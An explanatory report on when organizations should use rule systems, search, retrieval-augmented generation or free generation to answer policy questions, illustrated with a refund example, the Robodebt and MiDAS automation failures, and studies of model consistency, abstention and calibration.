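# When organizations should choose retrieval or rule systems over generative models

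## What are the four kinds of system, and how predictable is each?

Many organizations use software to answer questions that staff once answered, such as whether a claim is in time, which form to send, or what an insurance policy covers. This software comes in four broad kinds. The first includes rule systems, which apply conditions that people wrote, and scripted flows, which are dialogues in which someone wrote every step and reply beforehand. The second is a search system, which finds existing text and shows it unchanged. The third is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word. The fourth is free generation, in which the model writes from what it learned in training, with no required source. Some systems mix these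 kinds. In a hybrid system, a language model handles the wording while fixed rules decide or limit what happens.

Scripted programs go back at least to ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in 1966, while general-purpose language models reached a mass public only with ChatGPT in late 2022. The usual advice, to pick rules where an organization needs predictability and a language model where it needs range, is roughly right. But "predictable" covers several properties, and choosing a system that has one of them may not secure the others.

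### One question, four systems

An imaginary shop refunds any item for 30 days after delivery, and a faulty item for 60. A customer writes that a kettle delivered 40 days ago has started to leak, and asks whether they can still get their money back. Under the shop's policy, they can.

A rule system stores the two limits and a small table of conditions. It gets the delivery date from the order record and uses a tick box to check whether the item is faulty. It then counts the days, compares 40 with 60 and returns "eligible". A scripted flow reaches the same result by asking whether the item has a fault and showing the reply at the end of that branch. Neither uses the customer's own sentence, so someone who types the whole story into the order number box gets an error message.

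A search system stores the shop's help pages and an index to them. It scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, through shared words or similar meaning, and returns the best match unchanged. That may be the right paragraph, the one on faulty goods, but it could just as easily be the general paragraph on the 30-day limit, which is more about refunds and days than leaks. Either way, the customer has to work out how the text applies to the kettle.

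RAG starts from the same pages and index. The software puts the passages it finds into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes something like "Yes, because your kettle is faulty you have 60 days from delivery." The customer gets a direct answer that nobody at the shop has read.

In free generation, the system produces an answer using billions of numbers adjusted during training, without consulting any help pages. This shop's policy may never have appeared in the training text. The system returns a fluent paragraph on how refund periods usually work, which might match the shop's policy, but nothing in the process checks that it does.

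### Four things "predictable" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a predictable system is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input and stored data. "Predictable" can also mean that staff can read every possible output before launch. If a scripted flow has 80 replies, a lawyer can read them all in an afternoon. A third meaning is that someone can find the cause of an error. When the rule system turns down the kettle, a programmer can find the line where a colleague typed 30 instead of 60 and fix it for every later customer. Quite often, people who ask for a predictable system mean that its answers should be correct.

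A system can have some of these properties without the others. The mistyped rule gives every owner of a faulty kettle the same reply, a reviewer could have read that reply in advance, and an engineer can trace it, but it is wrong every time. A language model can answer the kettle question correctly even if its replies vary, no reviewer could have read them in advance, and no engineer can trace them.

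Engineers in older safety-critical fields have long kept such properties apart. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear practice to split reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They use "predictability" narrowly, to mean that a system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. They treat all four as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be erratic, while a limited one can be highly reliable within its limits.

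| System | Same output each time? | Can staff read all outputs in advance? | Can staff trace an error? | What correctness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and scripted flows | Yes | Yes for scripts; for a calculator they can read the rules, if not every result | Yes, to a condition or a data entry | Rules that match the policy, and true inputs |
| Search | Usually, until the pages or index change | They can read every passage, but not foresee which one each question will bring up | Mostly, to the page or the ranking | Accurate pages, and a match that fits the question |
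| RAG | Not by default | No, only the source documents | Partly: they can inspect the passages, much less the writing | The passages found, and what the model does with them |
| Free generation | Not by default | No | Rarely | What the model learned, and how it applies to the case |

### How a language model picks its next word

The "not by default" entries come from the way a model produces text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives every candidate for the next word a score. In their simplified version there are only four candidates, and "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

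p(word) = exp(score ÷ τ) / sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all candidates

With τ set to 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word. (It actually works on tokens, which can be words or pieces of words.) Each draw affects the ones after it because the new word becomes part of the input.

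τ is the temperature, the setting people lower to reduce randomness. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. At zero, the model always picks the most probable candidate.

None of this affects whether the model's most probable answer is true. Suppose that, asked about the kettle, a model gives the wrong answer, "30", a probability of 0.6 and the right answer, "60", a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1 it misinforms about six customers in ten, and at zero it misinforms all of them. If the probabilities were reversed, a temperature of zero would give every customer the right answer. Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most probable answer more often, whether or not that answer is right, so there's little reason to expect a general gain in accuracy. *LLM4Trust* (2026) tested language models on judgments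 of trustworthiness and found that lower temperatures gave more consistent output but had no clear relationship with accuracy.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully guarantee identical outputs either. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model writing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. Computers round off long decimals, so the total of many numbers depends very slightly on the order in which they are added. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other people's requests the server is handling. A tiny change in the total can put butter ahead, and the rest of the recipe then follows from butter. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), considers varying server load the main reason that nearly all commercial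 models give differing outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences matter for words with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made one model much more consistent than another in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where models graded the same material repeatedly. The rate of flipped verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Those are old, small models, and many newer ones no longer let users control the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature control, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model accepts a temperature setting but silently ignores it. An organization whose risk assessment relies on "temperature zero"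 should check that the setting still has an effect.

Engineers can remove the remaining variation by forcing the arithmetic into a fixed order. This makes a language model somewhat slower, but it can make it fully deterministic. Joshi and colleagues think this is a bad goal, since a single fixed output hides how close the alternatives were and makes a fragile model look reliable. That is a good argument about testing, but it's weaker at a refund desk, where two customers with the same kettle and the same dates should get the same answer.

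### The same question in other words

Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, though, and two customers almost never type the same sentence. The model calculates its probabilities from the entire input, so changing any word can change them. The change is usually too small to matter, but sometimes it makes a different word the most likely.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this at temperature zero. About 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the input was repeated exactly, and 57% when it was slightly altered. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9% and 27%. The measure counts any difference in the text, so a harmless change of phrasing counts as much as a changed answer. But *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier experiments on 11 classification tasks in which adding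 spaces or polite expressions changed some of the predictions themselves. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five paraphrases of each task. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions.

Repeating one prompt many times won't reveal the problem. In *When Stability Fails* (2026) models ranked genes from identical data, and each wording of the request gave highly stable results over repeated runs while two similar wordings gave different ones. (The two differed a little in emphasis, which may explain part of the gap.)

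The best current models are much steadier, but still not steady enough for one successful test to prove they are reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their chance of answering every question in a group correctly on all four tries averaged 85.8%. The test is harsh because the researchers kept only questions that some model had got wrong during the writing, and most of the errors involved images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

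Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, which greater consistency would not fix. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had it in only one of the four variants. A help desk tester who sees one version of a question pass has therefore learned less than they might think about whether the next version will pass.

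Search shares some of this weakness, since "refund" and "money back" may bring up different pages. A tick box has no wording to vary.

### Three ways to fail a user

In the shop example, telling the customer that the refund period is over would be a false answer. Telling them only that the shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery would be true but incomplete, because it leaves out the clause that decides the case. The incomplete answer would harm the customer as much as the false one, yet a reviewer checking each sentence against the policy would pass it. The customer might also get no answer, because the search finds nothing, the flow has no button for leaks, or the model declines.

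Each kind of system tends to fail differently. Rules and scripts tend to give no answer in cases their writers didn't foresee, and a false answer when the rule itself is wrong. Search tends to show the main provision without its exception. Language models tend to give a wrong answer rather than none. Of the 5,823 failed attempts that Kelly and colleagues recorded, 95% were wrong answers and only 3% were refusals, while nearly all the rest ran out of space before reaching an answer. Those models had no standing instructions, and an organization can write some that ask for more restraint. A hallucination is a generated statement that is false or that its source does not support. Models hallucinate because training rewards plausible text, which can be untrue.

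Sometimes a system should abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks a sufficiently reliable answer. Abstention is much less of a problem for the user when it is followed by a handover, in which the question passes to a person. It also complicates comparisons of error rates. Suppose one system answers 95 of 100 questions and gets 9 wrong, while another answers 60 and gets 2 wrong. The second looks far safer, but it leaves 40 questions unanswered. An error rate should therefore be reported with an answer rate, the share of questions within the system's scope that it answers.

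### What makes a deployment high-stakes

Consequence severity is how much harm follows if someone acts on a wrong output, including whether anyone can undo it. A wrong answer about a kettle costs someone the price of the kettle, but a claimant who is given the wrong deadline for appealing a benefit decision can lose the benefit and may not be able to get it back.

Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that sorts projects into four levels according to their effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems. The level also depends on how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. An older version described the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". Average performance is a poor guide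 to effects at the highest level. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average.

Severe, irreversible harm is enough by itself to make a deployment high-stakes. A more moderate error becomes more serious when the user can't spot it, because the user can't stop it before it causes harm. A clerk who knows the refund policy, for example, can catch a wrong limit when reviewing a drafted reply. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish tools whose output a person approves from customer-service chatbots whose output takes effect directly. They conclude that a system with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

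Members of the public are badly placed to do the clerk's job, since they ask because they don't know the answer. Errors don't always look odd, either. An AI grader classed 40% of the failures in Kelly and colleagues' test as near misses, off by one or wrong in a single element, and another grader put the share at 32%. An example of a near miss would be "30 days" where the policy has 60. The shop will find out about a wrong "yes" when the customer sends the kettle back, but a customer wrongly told "no" will probably throw it away, and the error won't show up in the shop's complaint figures.

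## How do rule systems and scripted flows work, and how do they fail?

To build a rule system, someone has to turn a written policy into conditions that a computer can check. In Australia, for example, people who receive unemployment payments have to complete tasks such as job searches and appointments, and those who keep failing to do so enter what officials call the Penalty Zone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that, until 2022, the law required a penalty for a further failure in this zone unless the person had a reasonable excuse. The first penalty was a week without payment, the second was two weeks, and the third was cancellation.

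### From a policy to a table to a script

To make a decision table, an analyst lists the facts that the decision depends on, phrases each as a yes/no condition and gives every combination a result. Slightly simplified, the Australian rule looks like this:

| Failed a task while in the Penalty Zone? | Reasonable excuse? | Two penalties already? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Payment continues |
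| Yes | Yes | – | Payment continues |
| Yes | No | No | One or two weeks without payment |
| Yes | No | Yes | Cancellation |

A dash means the answer makes no difference. Three yes/no conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The top row covers four of them, the next row covers two, and the remaining rows cover one each, so the table has no gaps.

To create a scripted flow, a writer turns each column into a question and each row into an ending. The dialogue might ask "Did you miss an appointment or task?" and, after a yes, "Did you have a good reason?", with buttons for reasons such as illness or a family emergency. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 review of banks' chatbots by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes this branching design and another in which the program looks for keywords in the customer's message and shows the preset reply attached to them.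 Shops, government offices and some mental-health apps use the same two designs.

The table looks more exact than it is, because someone has to judge whether a broken-down car is a reasonable excuse before the table can be applied.

### Testing every case

A rule with ten yes/no conditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and a computer can run them all in well under a second. Writing down the correct result for each case takes longer. At one minute per case, a person would need about 17 hours, which is tedious but possible. Nobody can test a language model this exhaustively, because there is no complete list of what people might type.

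Each added yes/no condition doubles the number of cases. Twenty conditions give 1,048,576 cases, which would take about two years to test at one minute each, so engineers usually split a large policy into small tables and test each one separately. Dates and amounts have too many possible values to test them all. If a limit is 30 days, testers check day 30 and day 31 and assume that other days behave like the tested day on the same side of the limit. Software can also search a table for combinations that match no row, or that match two rows with different results.

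Passing all these tests proves that the program follows the table, but not that the table follows the law. The person who writes the expected results probably reads the law the same way as the person who wrote the table, so a misreading passes all 1,024 cases. A missing condition passes too. If the analyst had forgotten reasonable excuses, the Australian table would have had four combinations instead of eight, and all four would have passed. This is true whether a lawyer or a language model drafts the table. The tests also assume the inputs are correct, so they can't detect that a claimant ticked the wrong box or an employer reported the wrong wages.

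Accepting free text brings back the problem of interpreting what people mean, which the yes/no conditions removed. Suppose a script looks for the keyword "sick". It finds no match in "I was in hospital" and returns an apology, but it matches "I wasn't sick, my car broke down" and replies with information about medical certificates.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered longer periods. The program spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021).

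A hypothetical worker earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that is A$500 a fortnight, so the program flags 13 fortnights of apparently hidden income. The division is correct, but the method relies on the assumption that people on benefits earn at a steady rate all year, and it would pass any test written by someone who shared that assumption. An expert report to the later public inquiry, summarized by its author in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, found steady earnings especially unlikely for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

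People then had to explain the difference. If they didn't give enough information, the government treated it as a debt and took the money out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

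The law was misread despite warnings before the launch. According to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry quoted in the 2026 judgment, lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and policy staff pointed out that it might produce wrong debts. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued.

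The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) repeats the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Officials opened about 81% of the roughly 1.15 million reviews after that point, based on the response's counts for each phase.

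The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Unlike a test suite, this would let people who don't share the rule writers' assumptions examine the rules.

The 2021 Robodebt settlement gave victims about A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, with the last payments expected by the end of July 2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

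### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to search for overpaid claimants, and it often determined, without any staff involvement, that they had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state first reviewed some of these cases, it found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong.

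The full review gave a lower but still very high figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The computer had made 40,195 of these findings alone, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and passed them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The state refunded $20.8 million. By then the accused had paid penalties and lost wages and tax refunds. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017).

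In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to, but the fraud finding was wrong because they hadn't meant to cheat. An overpayment can be calculated, but fraud depends on intent, and the program's records were poor evidence of intent. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimant hadn't earned them in the weeks of the claim. This is close to the mistake made independently in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

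### One error in every matching case

A faulty rule, like the shop's mistyped refund limit, gives the wrong result in every case it matches. When a clerk misunderstands a policy, the mistake affects only that clerk's files, and a colleague may well notice it. A faulty rule is harder to notice because no colleagues are handling the same kind of case correctly. The error rate for the whole caseload can look modest even when one group, such as people with irregular work, gets a wrong answer every time.

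The same regularity helps with the repair. Once officials accepted that averaging was unlawful, they could find the affected debts by checking which calculations had used it, without rereading hundreds of thousands of letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government decided in 2020 to reduce every debt that relied on averaging, even in part, to zero. By the end of March 2021 it had repaid A$723.1 million, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*. That was close to the total it had taken. An organization whose language model has given varied wrong answers to varied questions can correct the source or the instructions, but has no such simple way to find everyone it misinformed.

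A fault can be repaired this quickly only when the records show which cases it affected. Michigan's reviewers had to determine what each claimant had intended, so they went through the cases in what the agency called a "painstaking" review. Someone also has to want to look for the fault. Any programmer on the Robodebt project could have pointed to the line that divided the income, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

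### Keeping the rules current

The table at the start of this section stopped matching the law in April 2022, when the Australian parliament replaced officials' duty to reduce or cancel payments with a discretion to do so. An officer now had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding whether to reduce or cancel a payment. Both rows that impose a penalty should therefore have ended in "an officer decides", but nobody changed the system and it continued to cancel payments.

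The Ombudsman found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully as a result. The payment is below the poverty line, so they were badly placed to absorb the loss. The department that wrote the policy and the agency that ran the payments had not consulted each other enough while the law was being drafted, and neither's quality checks caught the mistake. The department paused the cancellations in July 2024, but 45 more went through under a related provision.

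This would have been easy to miss even with a full test. All eight cases in the table would still have given the expected results, because those results were as old as the rules. Someone has to be responsible for linking each rule to the sentence in the law behind it, and has to be told when that sentence changes.

That work costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and much more when something does. Deloitte spent from December 2024 to June 2025 checking the Australian system against its policy and business rules, according to the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) from DEWR, the employment department. In Michigan, eligibility requirements changed several times during the pandemic. By the end of 2023, about ten years after the first of the disputed fraud cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was calling its technology "antiquated" in *UIA says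 latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). Bridge Michigan reports that a replacement costs $78 million, though that covers a whole claims system and not just new rules.

Most organizations also publish written guidance, so those that use a rule system have to keep two versions of each policy consistent, one in prose and one in code.

### Menus with no way out

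Rule systems rarely fail disastrously. Usually, a customer gets stuck in a menu that has no option for their problem. The CFPB estimated that about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, when all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Many of these chatbots were simple rule-based programs, though banks were already starting to move to language models.

The bureau collected complaints about what it calls "doom loops". A virtual assistant kept sending one customer in circles on the day their card payment was due, and the customer expected a late fee. Another customer had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, from a company where they had no account, and the chat kept telling them to log in. In decision-table terms, there was no row for a person without an account. The bureau was also concerned that a chatbot might recognize a dispute only if the customer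 used particular words. A bank that doesn't register a dispute won't investigate it. We can't tell from complaints how common these problems were, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator.

The problem has persisted beyond that generation of bank chatbots. Since December 2021, the US tax agency, the IRS, has had a chatbot with preprogrammed replies for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the agency's official watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, lists 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or didn't recognize what the taxpayer had typed. The IRS had no performance measures of its own for the chatbot and began correcting these problems when the auditors pointed them out.

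Taxpayers also had to use the chatbot to reach a human. Staff could discuss a taxpayer's account only after an identity check, and for years taxpayers could get that check only by choosing the right prompts at the start. Those who chose other prompts could wait for a person, only to learn that the person couldn't discuss their account. The agency began testing a workaround in March 2025.

Of the live chats recorded for 2023 and 2024, 54% ended unresolved. In about 40% of those, the person left before anyone answered. These figures are questionable, because the same reports show one employee handling 603 chats at once when the limit was three. They also concern the handover and the staffing behind it more than the script, though a taxpayer who needs help experiences it all as one service.

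Managers can mistake this failure for success. Many customer-service teams track "containment", the share of chats that end without reaching staff, and a customer who gives up counts as contained. IRS officials credited their chatbots with a fall in telephone demand, but TIGTA replied that the officials couldn't know this without any analysis. An answer rate has the same weakness if it counts a question as answered whenever the script reaches an ending.

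Customers seem to hold failures against a chatbot. The consultancy Gartner (2026) found that only 27% would try one again after a bad experience, and it advises companies to start with a few issues that the chatbot reliably resolves. In a survey of 3,566 customers, Gartner (2026) found that 87% considered it essential to have the option of reaching a person when companies use generative AI, so using a language model evidently doesn't remove the demand for that option.

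### Was the technique to blame?

Defenders of rule systems can reply that the software was not to blame for any of this. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if done on paper, and ministers approved it. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian government places ultimate responsibility on the ministers of the day. The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper structural causes. If that is right, replacing the software would not have helped much.

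I think the technique was partly to blame, and so did the Royal Commission. The Ombudsman quotes the Commission as saying of the automation that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Automation made it easy to open more than a million reviews, and it left recipients to do the checking that officials would otherwise have had to do.

A rough comparison from Michigan gives mixed evidence on whether human review would have been enough. The agency reversed 85% of the findings made by the computer alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so their review can't be credited with the whole difference, and 44% is still a very high error rate for a safeguard. In Australia, officers helped process payment cancellations after the law changed. ACS's *Not lawful* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that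 the system left no room for the new discretion and that the officers didn't exercise it either. Reviewers will approve whatever the software proposes if they don't know that another outcome is possible.

The reply is right about where these errors began but much weaker on why they reached so many people and lasted so long. The same reasoning must also apply to language models, so an organization that blames the policy when its rules fail can hardly blame the technology when a model repeats an outdated help page.

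## Can a system answer by search alone, without writing anything new?

An organization that can't turn all its policies into decision tables usually still has them in writing, and a search system can show customers that text. This works well for questions that a document already answers. Choosing the right passage is difficult, and it is even harder to notice when no passage answers the question.

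### How a search ranks passages

Keyword search commonly uses a formula called BM25. It gives a passage points for each word that it shares with the question, and adds them up:

points for a word = rarity × f × 2.2 ÷ (f + 1.2 × L)

f is the number of times the word appears in the passage. L is 1 for a passage of average length and higher for a longer one, so a mention in a long passage counts for less. The numbers 2.2 and 1.2 come from common settings, and they make each repeat of a word count for less than the one before. Rarity is the natural logarithm of 1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5), where N is the total number of passages and n is the number that contain the word, so it is high for words that few passages contain.

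Suppose the shop has 100 help passages, all of average length. "Refund" appears in 40 of them, which gives it a rarity of 0.91, and "leak" appears in two, which gives it 3.70. A customer types "refund leak". The general passage on the 30-day limit contains "refund" five times but doesn't contain "leak", so it scores 1.62. The passage on faulty goods contains each word once, so it scores 4.61 and comes first. If its writer had used "defective" instead of "leak", it would have scored only 0.91 and ranked below the general passage.

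Search by meaning deals with this problem. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often hundreds long. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. The software then compares the question's list with each passage's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. With lists of only two numbers, the question might be (0.9, 0.4), the paragraph on faulty goods (0.8, 0.6) and the general paragraph (0.3, 0.95). The cosines are 0.97 and 0.66, so the software correctly ranks the paragraph on faulty goods first, even if it never mentions leaks.

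Matching questions by meaning can also return the wrong answer. "Can I return a faulty kettle after 40 days?" and "Can I return an unwanted kettle after 40 days?" would have very similar embeddings but opposite answers. Keyword search is often better at finding exact items such as form numbers, so many systems use both methods. Some then use a slower model that processes the question together with each of the top results and reorders them.

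In all these methods some passage comes first, even when none of them answers the question.

### Three ways to show only approved text

The simplest design is a list of stored answers. Staff write typical questions and attach an approved reply to each, and the software matches what the customer types to the nearest stored question. As with a scripted flow, a lawyer can read every reply before launch, but the customer doesn't have to work through a menu.

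The system can quote from long documents that nobody has turned into questions and answers. The safest way is to number the passages, have the search or a language model return a number, and let ordinary software copy that passage from the file. If a language model types out the quotation, it may change a word, so the software should reject any quotation that doesn't match the original. An exact quotation can also be too short to include an important condition. For example, "60 days from delivery" could be an exact quotation from the shop's policy and still leave out that it applies only to faulty items.

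A language model can also be used only to check whether the best stored answer fits the customer's question, returning yes or no. If it returns yes, the customer sees the stored answer. Otherwise, the system abstains or hands over to a person. No generated text reaches the customer, so the model can't invent a refund period, but it can still approve a stored answer to a different question.

### Judgment hallucination

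Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this error "judgment hallucination" in *RAL2M* and measure it as the share of unsuitable stored answers that the judge accepts. They took 10,020 question-and-answer pairs from public collections and generated 82,606 customer queries. Half were rewordings of a stored question, and half were different questions on the same topic. For each query, a search fetched the closest stored answer and some supporting text, and the judge accepted or rejected the answer.

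| Judge | Unsuitable answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity with a fixed cutoff | 38.3% | 53.1% |
| Single small language model (average) | 50.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 55.7% |
| Majority vote of five small models | 49.2% | 60.2% |
| Debate between models | 1.1% | 59.7% |
| The authors' weighted combination | 13.9% | 70.7% |

The debate looks nearly perfect in the first column, but its other scores imply that it accepted only about 7% of the suitable answers.

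Hong and colleagues' method learns from labelled examples which of five models to trust on each type of question, and which models tend to be wrong together. It performed best overall but still rejected nearly half of the suitable answers. With about 5,800 labelled queries, it was less accurate than a simple majority vote, and it needed about five times as many to beat every other method. Hong and colleagues expect an organization with a single subject area to need far fewer examples.

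These rates come from a deliberately hard test, and most real help desks probably get fewer unanswerable questions. If one question in ten had no suitable stored answer and the same rates applied, GPT-5 would approve about 77 answers per 100 questions, six of them unsuitable. The weighted combination would approve about 50, with one or two unsuitable. The models are also old, as GPT-5 is more than a year old and the five small models came out before it.

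### What happens when the right answer is missing

A test from October 2026 found the same weakness in newer models. It included decision models, which receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option instead of writing anything. TypeSafe released the first of them, Jev, in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 early papers and found no sign that this format is more accurate than reading the same probabilities from an ordinary language model. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and price. It is not quite deterministic, since 4 of 510 answers in one of the reviewed studies changed when the researchers repeated identical requests.

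Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested four decision models and six generative ones on CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from American court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The model has to pick the earlier case's holding (the point of law it decided) from five real holdings. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" was the right answer.

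| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (best generative) | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (worst generative) | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev was the most cautious, but its caution helped less than the first column suggests. Demir's accuracy figures imply that Jev also chose a wrong holding in about 460 of the 3,644 items that had a right one, compared with about 360 for Gemini. Counting both kinds of mistake, each model picked a wrong holding in 18% to 19% of all items. Jev also declined about 800 more of the items that had a right answer. On this evidence, Gemini was the better model for most purposes, although it cost about 19 times as much per question.

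The generative models were mostly inexpensive ones running with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

### Setting a threshold

A decision model returns a probability for "none" as well as for the other options, and the organization can choose how high that probability must be before the system abstains. If the shop's system gives "none" a probability of 0.3 on the kettle question, it will show the passage at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at a threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold makes the system abstain on more of the questions that have no answer, but also on more of those that do.

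In Demir's test, pplx-decider's own choices gave a false abstention rate of 1.8%. Setting a threshold that raised this to 4.2% cut its wrong picks on the unanswerable items from 56.5% to 42.3%. That is about 240 fewer wrong holdings in exchange for about 90 more needless abstentions. (Gemini still did slightly better at the same rate of false abstention, with 37.8%.)

No threshold could completely separate answerable from unanswerable items, because some answerable items got a higher probability of "none" than some unanswerable ones. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable item, pplx-decider gave the unanswerable item the higher probability 89% of the time, and Jev did so 78% of the time. Only a better model or better text to choose from can improve these figures, because they don't depend on the threshold.

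A system can also ask two models and accept an answer only when they agree. Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct answers barely changed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review.

### Can the probabilities be trusted?

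If a model is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. Without calibration, a threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten answers will be right. TypeSafe says that it trains Jev to be calibrated. But calibration describes groups of answers and can't guarantee any single one, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out.

The independent tests disagree, largely because they used different tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose from a list, and that its accuracy rose steadily as the researchers withheld its least confident answers. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on scoring search results, the task closest to a help desk's. Of the passages Jev scored above 0.9, human assessors judged only 66% relevant. *How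 Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 15 medical datasets and found that about 80% of the answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were right. One version of Jev gave 1,819 answers a probability of exactly 1, and 102 of them were wrong.

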